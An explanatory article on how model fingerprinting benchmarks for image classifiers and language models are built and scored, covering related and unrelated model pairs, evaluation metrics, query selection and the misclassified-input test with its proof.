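# Benchmarks for model fingerprinting: how they are built, why many are easy to solve, and what a match proves

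## What a fingerprinting benchmark tests

A model fingerprint is a set of characteristics that can be used to recognise a trained AI model, or a modified copy of it, without having marked the model beforehand. The characteristics may be in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or in its behaviour, such as its answers to a fixed list of questions. To check whether a suspect model is related to a reference model, an investigator takes the same measurements of both and judges from how similar the results are. A fingerprinting benchmark is a collection of model pairs already known to be related or unrelated. Researchers run a fingerprinting method on every pair and count how often it gives the right answer.

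Developers use fingerprints to find out whether somebody has taken their model and renamed it. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which fingerprinting helped to show that a student group at Stanford had copied a model called MiniCPM. Customers who rent a model over the internet have a different worry, because they cannot see which model is answering. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. At 11 of them, the answers followed a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights.

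A watermark also identifies a model, but the owner adds it deliberately before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Watermarks therefore can't help identify models already released without one, but fingerprints can. The literature uses the two terms inconsistently. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies embedded marks as "invasive fingerprinting". In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of trigger-and-reply mark called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They, like Shao and colleagues, call every embedded mark a watermark and reserve "fingerprint" for traits that nobody planted.

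### One comparison, step by step

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides a fingerprinting method into three steps: choosing the inputs, turning each model's answers into a compact record, and deciding from the two records whether to flag the suspect model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this process with language models.

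The reference model is Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. One suspect is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made by training the reference further to follow instructions. The other is Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model that the benchmark labels as unrelated. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 40 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The similarity score is the share of questions on which the suspect favours the same option as the reference. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched on 39 of the 40, and Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, about what random guessing would give. The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which the suspect and the reference differ, which is 2.5% for the first suspect and 75% for the second. The last step is to set a threshold, and here any cut-off between 10 and 39 matches classifies both suspects correctly.

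The gap between the related and unrelated models depended largely on the choice of questions. The 40 selected questions were ones where the reference model consistently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated third model seldom makes the same mistake. With 40 questions drawn at random, the related model matched the reference on 32 and the unrelated one on 21. An investigator who had decided in advance to count a match on at least half the questions as evidence of a relationship would have wrongly flagged the unrelated model.

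Godinot and colleagues note that the owner needs a pool of fingerprints from unrelated models to set the threshold for a match, so the verdict depends on which unrelated models the owner collected. The suspect's answers can also be noisy, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The full Stemma test therefore presents each question four times, with the options in rotated order, for 160 observations per suspect. An unreadable answer counts as a mismatch.

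### Lineage, change and identification

The Qwen comparison tests whether the suspect model descends from the reference model. Shao and colleagues define descent as inheriting a substantial portion of the reference's learned weights, and with them its behaviour. A good lineage test gives the same result despite small modifications, since someone who takes a model will often alter it.

A change test checks whether the suspect differs from the reference at all. Gao and colleagues formalize this as a test of the hypothesis that P = Q, where P is the distribution of the reference's answers to a fixed set of prompts and Q is the distribution of the suspect's answers to the same prompts. The test should catch even small modifications.

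In identification, the tester starts without suspecting a particular model and tries to determine which known model is answering. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) separates this task from what it calls detection, where the tester first guesses a model or a family of models and then checks the guess. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), a well-known identification method, told 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries.

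Lineage tests and change tests need separate benchmarks because the correct answer for the same kind of copy can differ between them. Companies often store each model weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory, and the rounding shifts the model's answers a little without any new training. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, an 8-bit copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is a positive pair with its original, so a method that labels the two unrelated has failed. Gao and colleagues include 8-bit copies of Llama and Mistral models among the distortions that their test ought to flag, so a method that labels such a copy identical has failed. Comparing two weight files byte by byte, if both were available, would be a perfect change test but almost worthless as a lineage test, because one step of further training would make the files differ.

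The tasks also differ in difficulty when the data are the same. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. Assigning a model to its nearest neighbour's family was correct 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Checking a claimed identity worked better, with an equal error rate of 7.3% (the error rate at the threshold where impostors are accepted as often as real models are rejected). The impostors were other models in the collection, so this figure doesn't show how well the method would catch a slightly altered copy of the real model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also checked a claimed identity. Their audit compares one advertised endpoint with its official counterpart and returns only SAME or DIFFERENT. They measured its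 detection rate on substitutions by models of the same or a lower tier.

### What the tester can see

Most methods assume that the tester has full access to the reference model but only limited access to the suspect. In the most limited case, the suspect returns only a label, such as "beagle" for a photograph, or plain text if it is a chatbot. Maho and colleagues also consider image services that return the top three or five labels in order, without probabilities.

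At the next level of access, the suspect also returns probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, so a single answer carries far more information than the word alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

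At the highest level of access, called white-box, the tester has the suspect model's weights and can inspect them and all of the model's intermediate computations. This is normal for models that anyone may download. Querying a model from outside is called black-box access. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box level in between for testers who see limited internal information.

### What may have happened to the suspect

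Benchmarks build their related pairs by modifying a reference model in known ways, or by collecting copies that other people have modified. The same few modifications come up again and again:

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. All the weights may move, usually by a little.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices alongside them.
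- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, as in the 8-bit example.
- Pruning removes a share of the weights, often the smallest ones, by setting them to zero.
- Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher".
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Model extraction trains a new model on answers that the copier has collected by querying the reference.

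In the last case, the copier never uses the reference model's weights and may even use a different architecture. Researchers disagree on whether the result is a copy. Godinot and colleagues count an extracted model as stolen because they are concerned with theft of a model's capabilities. Shao and colleagues define a copy by inherited weights, which fits an extracted model badly. Distillation raises a similar problem, since the student behaves like its teacher but may have started from another model's weights. Zhang and colleagues classify models by their weights, so their benchmark places a Mistral model trained on text from a DeepSeek model in the Mistral group.

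A provider can also change a model's answers without modifying the model itself, by placing standing instructions before the user's question, adding documents to the prompt, or adjusting the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A lineage test should give the same result despite these changes, but they may be what the customer wants a change test to detect.

### Scoring a method

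Suppose a benchmark has ten pairs, five related and five unrelated, and a lineage test gives them these invented similarity scores:

| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Related (positive) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Unrelated (negative) | 0.70, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the test flags four of the five related pairs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also flags one of the five unrelated pairs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so each is hard to interpret alone.

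TPR at 5% FPR is the highest share of related pairs that the test can catch while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the unrelated ones. With five unrelated pairs, a single false alarm is 20%, so the cap allows none. The threshold must therefore be above 0.70, and the test catches three of the five related pairs, or 60%. A benchmark needs at least 20 unrelated pairs before a 5% cap allows even one false alarm, and 100 before a 1% cap does.

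AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Here, there are 25 ways to choose one related pair and one unrelated pair. The related pair scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, the related pair scores 0.60 or 0.40 and the unrelated pair scores 0.70. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92.

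Partial AUC keeps only the part of the curve where false alarms are rare, commonly FPR from 0 to 5%. In the example the TPR is 0.6 throughout that stretch, so the area A is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Zhang and colleagues rescale the area so that random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. With α = 0.05 as the upper limit, the formula is

½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)],

which comes to about 0.79.

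If the unrelated pair at 0.70 scored 0.97 instead, the AUC would fall to 0.80, which still looks respectable. But that pair would now have the highest score in the benchmark, so any threshold low enough to catch a copy would also flag the unrelated pair. TPR at 5% FPR would be zero, and partial AUC would drop to 0.49. Milder versions of this happen with real methods. When Shao and colleagues compared TRAP, which uses specially optimised prompts to force a chosen reply, with the test of Gao and colleagues, TRAP had the higher AUC (0.712 against 0.654) but the lower partial AUC (0.625 against 0.672). Since a false match can do someone legal or reputational harm, as Zhang and colleagues warn, performance at low false positive rates matters more than the average over the whole curve.

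The meaning of a false alarm is reversed in a change test, where it means reporting an unchanged model as changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compute AUC using comparisons of a model with itself as the negatives and comparisons of the model with an altered version as the positives.

### Why so much rests on the benchmark

A change test's false-alarm rate can be set in advance. Gao and colleagues draw two sets of answers from the reference itself, measure how much they differ by chance, repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these comparisons exceed it. A lineage test can't be calibrated this way, because it must avoid false alarms on any model that other people developed independently, and nobody can draw a random sample of all such models. Godinot and colleagues say that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, and conclude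 that strong empirical evaluation is essential.

One exception is *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which criticises the usual thresholds as heuristics without provable error control. Its procedure returns a set of candidate ancestors and guarantees that, given enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. This bounds the risk of missing an ancestor, but the protection against naming a false one assumes that unrelated candidates are all equally far from the target model. That assumption may well fail when two independent models have similar training data.

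For most methods, the false-alarm rate comes from measurements on a benchmark, and it holds only to the extent that the benchmark's unrelated pairs resemble unrelated models in the real world. Godinot and colleagues found reason to doubt the existing benchmarks because, on two of them, checking whether the suspect repeats the reference model's mistakes did about as well as the much more elaborate methods in the literature.

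## Choosing the pairs of models

The two benchmarks that Godinot and colleagues doubted, ModelReuse and SACBench, consist of image classifiers because most fingerprinting research has dealt with such models. An image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. Benchmarks for language models are built in a similar way. For example, LeaFBench, from Shao and colleagues, contains 149 models built on 7 foundation models.

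Godinot and colleagues define a benchmark formally as a triplet (V, S, U). V is a set of reference models. For each reference model h in V, S(h) is the set of models derived from h, and U(h) is the set of models unrelated to h. Pairing h with a member of S(h) gives a positive pair, and pairing it with a member of U(h) gives a negative pair. The true positive rate is an average over the reference models:

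TPR = (1/|V|) × Σ [number of models in S(h) that the test flags / |S(h)|],

where the sum runs over every h in V and the bars stand for the size of a set. The false positive rate has the same form, with U(h) in place of S(h).

Each reference model therefore counts equally, however many copies it has. Suppose a test detects all ten copies of one reference model and misses both copies of another. It detects 10 of 12 copies, or 83%, but its TPR is the average of 100% and 0%, which is 50%. This stops a model with many copies from dominating the result. If V contains only one model, though, the TPR depends entirely on that model, and a method may score well just because it happens to suit it.

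In a poster, Godinot and colleagues describe one way to build the sets of pairs. The builder trains several models independently and applies the same list of modifications to each. A reference model forms positive pairs with its own modified versions and negative pairs with the modified versions of the other models. Godinot and colleagues consider the true positive rate easy to estimate, since a builder can list the modifications that a copier is likely to try, but they call the false positive rate "intractable".

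### How the copier got the model

The benchmark's builder first decides how the imaginary copier obtained the reference model. In a leak, the copier has the architecture and weights and can run the model unchanged. In model extraction, the copier has only the reference model's answers.

What the copier learns from each answer depends on the service. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, the paper behind SACBench, simulate two cases. If the service returns probabilities, the new model learns by minimising

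α × KL + (1 − α) × CE.

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and CE (cross-entropy) penalises the new model for giving a low probability to the class the reference model predicted. α sets the balance between them. Before computing KL, Guan and colleagues flatten both sets of probabilities so that the small probabilities of the other classes carry more weight. If the service returns only labels, the copier drops the KL term and treats the reference model's label as correct.

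The copier also needs images to send to the reference model. Some benchmarks assume that the copier has the model's own training images without their labels, and others assume that it has an unrelated collection.

### How the copier disguised it

A copier who expects an investigation can change the model's weights, inputs or outputs. Pruning, quantization and fine-tuning change the weights. The copier can change the inputs by compressing each incoming image as a JPEG or reducing its number of colour levels before passing it to the model, which may spoil a carefully crafted test image. Godinot and colleagues mention changing the outputs by returning only the top few labels, or by averaging the answers over slightly different versions of the same image.

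Some disguises target a particular kind of fingerprint. Many methods show the suspect model adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the reference model answer wrongly, and check whether the suspect makes the same error. A copier can respond with adversarial training, which means training the copy on such images until it resists them. Guan and colleagues apply this to models they have already extracted.

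A modified copy is only useful if it still works. Maho and colleagues therefore require a modified model to lose less than 15% of the original's accuracy, in relative terms, so a copy of a classifier with 80% accuracy must stay above 68%. Without such a rule, a benchmark can include copies that nobody would use. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ModelReuse, counts MobileNet models with 80% of their weights pruned as positives, despite their poor accuracy. Guan and colleagues found that their own method failed to recognize a copy once pruning passed 60%, but set this failure aside because such a copy was much less accurate than the unrelated models. Both choices are defensible, but they make pruning scores hard to compare.

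ModelReuse and SACBench contain no altered inputs or noisy outputs, but the collection by Maho and colleagues does include altered inputs. They made its 1,081 models by applying ten types of variation to 35 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

### What counts as unrelated

The most obvious candidate for a negative pair is a model trained on other data. A model with another architecture but the same task is a closer match, and a model retrained with the same architecture, data and procedure but a different random seed is closer still. Maho and colleagues point out that even the retrained model differs from the original, because training involves chance, so their boundaries between classes fall in different places. The two are a fair negative pair because neither was copied from the other, but a test has far less evidence for telling them apart.

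### ModelReuse, SACBench and FingerBench

*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) added a third benchmark, FingerBench, because earlier researchers had each tested their methods on their own models. But in all three cases, the researchers who built the benchmark published it alongside their own new fingerprinting method.

| | ModelReuse | SACBench | FingerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Oxford Flowers (102 classes), Stanford Dogs (120 classes) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) | CIFAR-10 |
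| Fine-tuning or transfer to a new task | 12 models | Last layer or all layers; transfer to other images or classes | 4 models |
| Pruning | 36 models, at 20%, 50% and 80% | Yes | 9 models, at 10% to 90% |
| Quantization | 12 models, at 8 bits | No | No |
| Random noise added to weights | No | No | 9 models |
| Adversarial training | No | After extraction | 10 models |
| Distillation or extraction | 24 models | 20 models for each of three kinds | 30 models |
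| Models trained independently, and their variants | 28 | 20 | 91 |

ModelReuse has 114 models. Li and colleagues started from two public ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet18 and a MobileNetV2. They adapted each one separately to flowers and to dogs, retraining 10%, 50% or all of the layers, which gave 12 models. They then made pruned, quantized, distilled and extracted models from those 12. Each of the 84 derived models forms a positive pair with its parent. Another 60 pairs join an ImageNet classifier to a "grandchild", such as a pruned flower model, for a total of 144.

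In half of these 144 pairs, the two models have different lists of classes, so a test that compares labels can't run on them. The version of ModelReuse that Godinot and colleagues used has no transfer pairs. ModelReuse scores in different papers may therefore cover different pairs.

For each positive pair, Li and colleagues made 71 negative pairs by replacing one of the two models with an unrelated one. A method gets the positive pair right only if it scores that pair higher than all 71 negative pairs, so the test doesn't need a threshold.

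Godinot and colleagues use the name SACBench for the models of Guan and colleagues, who split the CIFAR-10 training images in half between an imaginary owner and an imaginary attacker. The main reference model is a VGG network, an older architecture for image recognition, and Guan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet34. They trained five models for every attack and architecture but don't give a total. A later paper, *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan et al., 2024), reports 20 unrelated models across the same four architectures, so a 5% cap on the false alarm rate permits one false alarm.

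FingerBench has 154 models. Its only reference model, a ResNet18, is one of the 63 positives. Of the 91 negatives, 63 are "mirror" models. Yang and Lai trained the reference on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and a second ResNet18 on the other half, then modified both in the same ways. If a test flags a copy of the reference with half its weights pruned, running the test on the matching mirror model shows whether it would also flag a ResNet18 that was pruned the same way but not copied from the reference. The other 28 negatives are 14 models with other architectures, trained from scratch, and 14 ResNet18 students distilled from them.

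### Doubtful labels

Everyone agrees that a slightly pruned model is a copy, but extracted models are harder to classify. Li and colleagues label them as positives, but write that stealing a model this way is "almost equivalent to retraining it", since the copier uses the reference only to produce training data. Godinot and colleagues count extraction as theft, but regard detecting it as a fundamentally different task from detecting a modified copy, partly because extraction takes the copier much more effort.

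A merged model has at least two parents. The formal definition allows the merged model to belong to S(h) for both of them, but doesn't allow degrees of membership. If somebody averages two models, weighting the first at 90% and the second at 10%, the result clearly derives from the first. Whether it also derives from the second depends on how much inheritance the benchmark's builder requires. None of the three image benchmarks includes merged models.

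Heavy fine-tuning raises the same question of degree. Maho and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the copier lacks the data, skill or computing power to retrain a model more than a little. Guan and colleagues include it. In one experiment, the copier retrains all the layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise ten different classes. When their method used only the suspect's labels, its AUC on these copies was 0.0, meaning that it rated practically every copy as less similar to the reference than the unrelated models were. When it used probabilities, the AUC was 1.0, so the copies were still recognisable.

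Sibling models, which share a parent, also complicate the choice of pairs. If two companies each fine-tune the same public ImageNet model to recognise flowers, neither has copied the other, but both models inherit weights from the same parent. A builder should label them related if the benchmark tests for a shared ancestor, but unrelated if it tests whether the suspect came from the reference. The method of Li and colleagues also can't distinguish parent from child, because its similarity score is symmetric.

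ModelReuse shows how much these decisions can affect a method's score. ModelDiff, the method published with it, got 132 of the 144 positive pairs right, or 91.7%, and the 12 failures were the 12 extracted models. If the builder decided that extraction isn't copying and moved those 12 pairs to the negatives, ModelDiff would get all 132 positives right, and its failure to distinguish the extracted models from unrelated ones would count as correct.

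If the builder also requires inherited weights, another 24 pairs would no longer count as copies, because distillation, as Li and colleagues note, resets a model's weights. Twelve of these pair a distilled model with its parent, and 12 pair one with its grandparent. ModelDiff scored all 24 above every unrelated pair, so they would become false alarms at the threshold Li and colleagues recommend, which is the highest score among unrelated models. As the definition of a copy changes, the same method with the same scores goes from missing 12 copies to missing none, and then to wrongly flagging 24 pairs. Reporting each kind of pair separately, as Godinot and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own definition.

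### Easy and hard negatives

The choice of unrelated models affects every method's score. Let δ be the disagreement rate between the reference and an unrelated suspect, meaning the probability that they answer a random input differently. A crude test sends n random inputs and flags the suspect only if it gives the same answer as the reference every time. This test always flags an exact copy, and it wrongly flags the unrelated model with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ.

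If δ is 50%, five inputs reduce the risk of a false alarm to 3%. If δ is 5%, five inputs leave the risk at 77%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 inputs. So if a benchmark's unrelated models all disagreed with the reference half the time, the crude test and any sensible method would both look excellent, and the benchmark couldn't show which was better.

Hard negatives are unrelated models with a small δ, the share of inputs on which they disagree. Good classifiers for the same task tend to be hard negatives for one another, because two of them can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Their δ therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 2% for two classifiers with 99% accuracy.

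In SACBench, some unrelated models are about as accurate as the reference model and others are much less accurate. The VGG reference model has an accuracy of 87.3%, and the unrelated VGG models average 87.8%, so they disagree with it on at most about 25% of inputs. The unrelated MobileNet models average only 77.0%, so they must disagree with the reference on at least 10% of inputs just because they make more mistakes. This makes them easier to distinguish from the reference for a reason that has nothing to do with ancestry.

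Easy negatives can also hide a failure on the hard ones, because the false positive rate is an average over all the negatives. If a test wrongly flags all ten hard negatives in a benchmark but none of the 190 easy ones, its false positive rate is 10/200, or 5%, which meets the usual limit.

A threshold is also unreliable when it is set using few unrelated models. Guan et al. use only four, and set the threshold at the score of the one closest to the reference. If a fifth unrelated model is drawn from the same population, each of the five is equally likely to be the closest, so the new one has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 unrelated models. The risk is higher if an unrelated suspect is harder to distinguish from the reference than the models used for calibration.

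Even with its mirror models, FingerBench leaves out the hardest case, an unrelated model with the same training data as the reference. Yang and Lai trained the reference on one half of the images and the unrelated models on the other half, so a test that only detected which images a model had learned from could do well on much of the benchmark without measuring descent. ModelReuse has a similar gap. When the reference descends from the ImageNet ResNet18, the unrelated models either descend from a MobileNetV2 or never trained on ImageNet. None descends from a second ResNet18 trained independently on ImageNet.

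In a real dispute, the suspect will probably be a competing model with similar accuracy, and perhaps with the same public architecture and training images. The owner is unlikely to suspect a model that does a different job or does the same job badly. A false positive rate measured on hard negatives is therefore a better estimate of the risk of a false match in a dispute, although it would overstate that risk for an investigator who screens thousands of miscellaneous models.

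## Choosing the queries, and the simple test to run first

Two good classifiers for the same task agree on most ordinary inputs, even if they are unrelated. A tester who can make only a hundred or so queries therefore needs inputs on which a copy agrees with the reference model but an unrelated model doesn't.

Godinot and colleagues divide a fingerprinting method into three steps: query sampling (choosing those inputs), representation (the compact record) and detection (the verdict). A researcher can change one step and keep the other two. Godinot and colleagues recombined the steps of four published methods into about 100 new methods, many of them worse than the originals.

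### Four ways to choose the inputs

Uniform sampling draws inputs at random, usually from the images the owner used to train or test the reference model. It needs no preparation, but it uses most of the queries on images that every competent model classifies correctly. Li and colleagues concluded in 2021 that normal images were ineffective for detecting copies. They give the example of an ordinary photograph of a cat, to which classifiers trained on completely different data would respond alike.

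Adversarial sampling produces adversarial examples, which exploit differences between classifiers' boundaries. If the tester alters a cat photograph just enough for the reference model to label it a dog, a copy will usually label it a dog too, while an unrelated model may still label it a cat. Finding the right alteration normally requires the reference model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output.

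*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) uses a number k to set how far to push the image. It alters the image until the reference model's score for the new class exceeds its score for the old one by at least k. If k is small, pruning or fine-tuning can easily flip a copy's answer, so the tester misses copies. But unrelated models start to give the same answer when k is large, and the tester wrongly flags them.

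Cao and colleagues choose k by experiment. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, instead derive a range for the distance. They find the smallest alteration that changes the reference model's answer and multiply it by a stretch factor. The factor's lower limit depends on how much a modification can shift the reference model's scores, and its upper limit depends partly on how confidently unrelated models classify the original image. Nobody can measure these quantities over all possible models, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from a sample of modified copies and a sample of unrelated models. If no stretch factor satisfies both limits, they discard the image.

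A tester can also use unmodified images and keep only those that the reference model gets wrong, which Godinot and colleagues call negative sampling. This requires labelled images and the reference model's answers, but no gradients. Guan and colleagues narrow the selection further by distilling several "surrogate" copies from the reference and keeping only the images that the reference and all the surrogates get wrong. They also suggest dropping any image that independently trained models get wrong.

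The last approach, subsampling, makes many variations of a few seed images. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced ZestOfLIME, which divides each image into patches and hides different combinations of them. One version of Guan and colleagues' method pastes a piece of one image onto another and flips the result, which makes the images harder to classify. Subsampling suits an owner with few images, but it can require many queries. By default, ZestOfLIME makes 1,000 variations of each of 128 images, for a total of 128,000 queries (*Bad Citrus*, 2022).

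### Records and decisions

The simplest record is the raw list of answers, either labels or scores. The tester compares each answer with the reference model's answer to the same query. This comparison fails if the two models have different lists of classes.

A pairwise record avoids the problem by using queries in pairs, such as a normal image and its adversarial version, and storing the distance between the model's two answers to each pair. A hundred queries give 50 distances, which can be compared between two models even if one classifies flowers and the other classifies dogs.

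A listwise record extends the comparison to every pair of answers, so a hundred queries give a table of 100 × 100 similarities. If oᵢ is the list of probabilities that the model returns for image i, one measure that Guan and colleagues use is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖).

The value is 1 when the model returns the same probabilities for both images, and close to 0 when it confidently assigns them to different classes.

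To detect theft, most methods compute a distance or similarity between the two records and apply a threshold. A method called MetaV instead trains a second classifier that takes both records and returns a probability of theft. Some methods combine several measurements. DeepJudge, described in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), sets a threshold for each of its metrics and flags the suspect if more than half exceed their thresholds.

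The four methods that Godinot and colleagues broke into components include SAC, by Guan and colleagues, and ModelDiff, by Li and colleagues.

| Method | Inputs | Record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Adversarial images near a class boundary | Raw labels | Share of matching labels |
| ModelDiff | Normal images paired with adversarial versions | Pairwise distances | Cosine similarity |
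| SAC | Misclassified images, or pasted and flipped ones | Listwise similarities | Average absolute difference between the two tables |
| ZestOfLIME | Seed images with patches hidden | Weights of simple models fitted to the answers | Cosine distance |

ZestOfLIME processes the answers more than the other methods do. For each seed image, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are hidden. The linear model's weights show how much each patch contributes to that output. ZestOfLIME then joins the weights for all the seed images into one long list per classifier. These lists can be compared even when the classifiers have different architectures.

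The choice of inputs seems to matter more than the form of the record. On their poster, Godinot and colleagues report that negative sampling greatly improves existing methods and that representation "doesn't matter much". For example, when they started IPGuard's alterations from misclassified images instead of arbitrary ones, the method's TPR at 5% FPR on ModelReuse rose by 10 percentage points.

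Sending more queries helps only up to a point. Godinot and colleagues found that most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and that ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400. They suspect that more queries make the pairwise and listwise records of all models, related or not, more alike.

### The misclassified-input test

Godinot and colleagues also reduced negative sampling to a baseline that needs almost no machinery:

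1. Draw a labelled input at random and run the reference model on it. Repeat until the reference model gives a wrong answer.
2. Send that input to the suspect model.
3. If the suspect gives the same wrong answer, flag it as a copy. Otherwise, clear it.

The test is called the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Training pushes every model towards the same right answers, so a shared right answer is weak evidence of copying. Mistakes vary more between models. A classifier of 102 kinds of flower can mislabel a photograph in 101 ways, and the wrong label it gives depends partly on accidents of its training, which a copy inherits.

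This doesn't hold for every mistake. Some images mislead many models in the same way, and if the dataset's label is wrong, every model that recognises the image correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Removing images that unrelated models also get wrong, as Guan and colleagues suggest, would deal with both cases, but the basic test doesn't include this step.

The owner does the search for misclassified inputs, so it doesn't count towards the query budget, but it does require enough labelled data. A reference model with 90% accuracy makes about one mistake in ten images, so finding ten queries takes about 100 labelled images. At 99.9% accuracy, it takes about 10,000. Maho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't handle classifiers with almost perfect accuracy.

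### What the test guarantees

Unusually for a fingerprinting method, the test comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses the following symbols, with all probabilities taken over inputs x drawn from the same distribution:

- h is the reference model and h′ is the suspect model. h(x) and h′(x) are their answers to x, and c(x) is the correct answer.
- α is the accuracy of the reference model, meaning the probability that h(x) = c(x). α′ is the accuracy of the suspect. Their error rates are 1 − α and 1 − α′.
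- δ is the disagreement rate, meaning the probability that h(x) ≠ h′(x).
- δ_C is the disagreement rate on the reference model's mistakes, meaning the probability that h(x) ≠ h′(x) given that h(x) ≠ c(x).

Godinot and colleagues prove two things. If the suspect is an exact copy, the test always flags it. If the suspect is a different model, a single query clears it with probability

δ_C ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

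The first part is immediate, because identical models give identical answers to every input, including the one that the test selects. (This assumes that a model always answers the same input in the same way, which is true of an ordinary image classifier but usually not of a chatbot.)

For the second part, note that the test clears a suspect exactly when the two models differ on a randomly chosen mistake of the reference. By definition, the probability of this is δ_C. Now split all disagreements according to whether the reference model is wrong or right:

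δ = P(the models differ and h is wrong) + P(the models differ and h is right).

Whenever the models differ and h is right, h′ must be wrong. The last term therefore can't exceed the suspect's error rate, 1 − α′, which leaves

P(the models differ and h is wrong) ≥ δ − (1 − α′).

Dividing both sides by 1 − α, the probability that h is wrong, turns the left side into δ_C and completes the proof.

Suppose the reference model and the suspect model are each 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of inputs. On 1,000 images, each model makes 100 mistakes, and the two disagree 150 times. When they disagree on an image the reference gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so at most 100 of the disagreements can be of this kind. The other 50 or more must be among the reference's 100 mistakes. An input picked at random from those mistakes therefore reveals a difference between the models with probability at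 least 0.5, compared with 0.15 for an input picked at random from all 1,000.

The gap widens quickly with more queries. The chance that the unrelated suspect agrees with the reference on all ten independently drawn misclassified inputs is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. For ten random inputs, the chance is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. The tester would need 43 random inputs to bring it below 0.001.

With a disagreement rate of 0.01, however, the formula gives (0.01 − 0.1) / 0.1 = −0.9. A probability can't be negative, so this lower bound guarantees nothing about a suspect that differs so little from the reference.

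The bound is also lower than it needs to be when the two models are equally accurate. The suspect alone then gets as many images wrong as the reference alone does. The models disagree on all of these images, and any other disagreement must be on an image that both get wrong. At least half of all disagreements therefore fall on the reference's mistakes, so δ_C ≥ δ / (2(1 − α)). This raises the bound in the example from 0.5 to 0.75. The table compares the figures for two models that are both 90% accurate.

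| Disagreement rate | Chance that one random input shows a difference | Bound of Godinot and colleagues | Bound for equal accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.90 (no guarantee) | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

So for equally accurate models, misclassified inputs are always more informative than random ones, as long as the accuracy is above 50% and the models differ at all. This can fail when the models' accuracies differ. If a modification changes 1% of the answers, all of which the reference had right, the suspect still repeats every mistake the reference makes, and the test will flag it however many queries the tester sends.

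### Combining several queries

A tester who sends several misclassified inputs needs a rule for combining the results. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which flags the suspect if it repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes, and they note that repetition reduces errors exponentially. For an unrelated suspect, this is true only if δ_C is above 0.5. When δ_C is 0.75, the probability of wrongly flagging the suspect falls from 25% with a single query to 3.4% with a vote over 11 queries. When δ_C is 0.3, that probability rises from 70% to 92%. At exactly 0.5, which is all that the original bound guarantees in the worked example, voting over an odd number of queries makes no difference.

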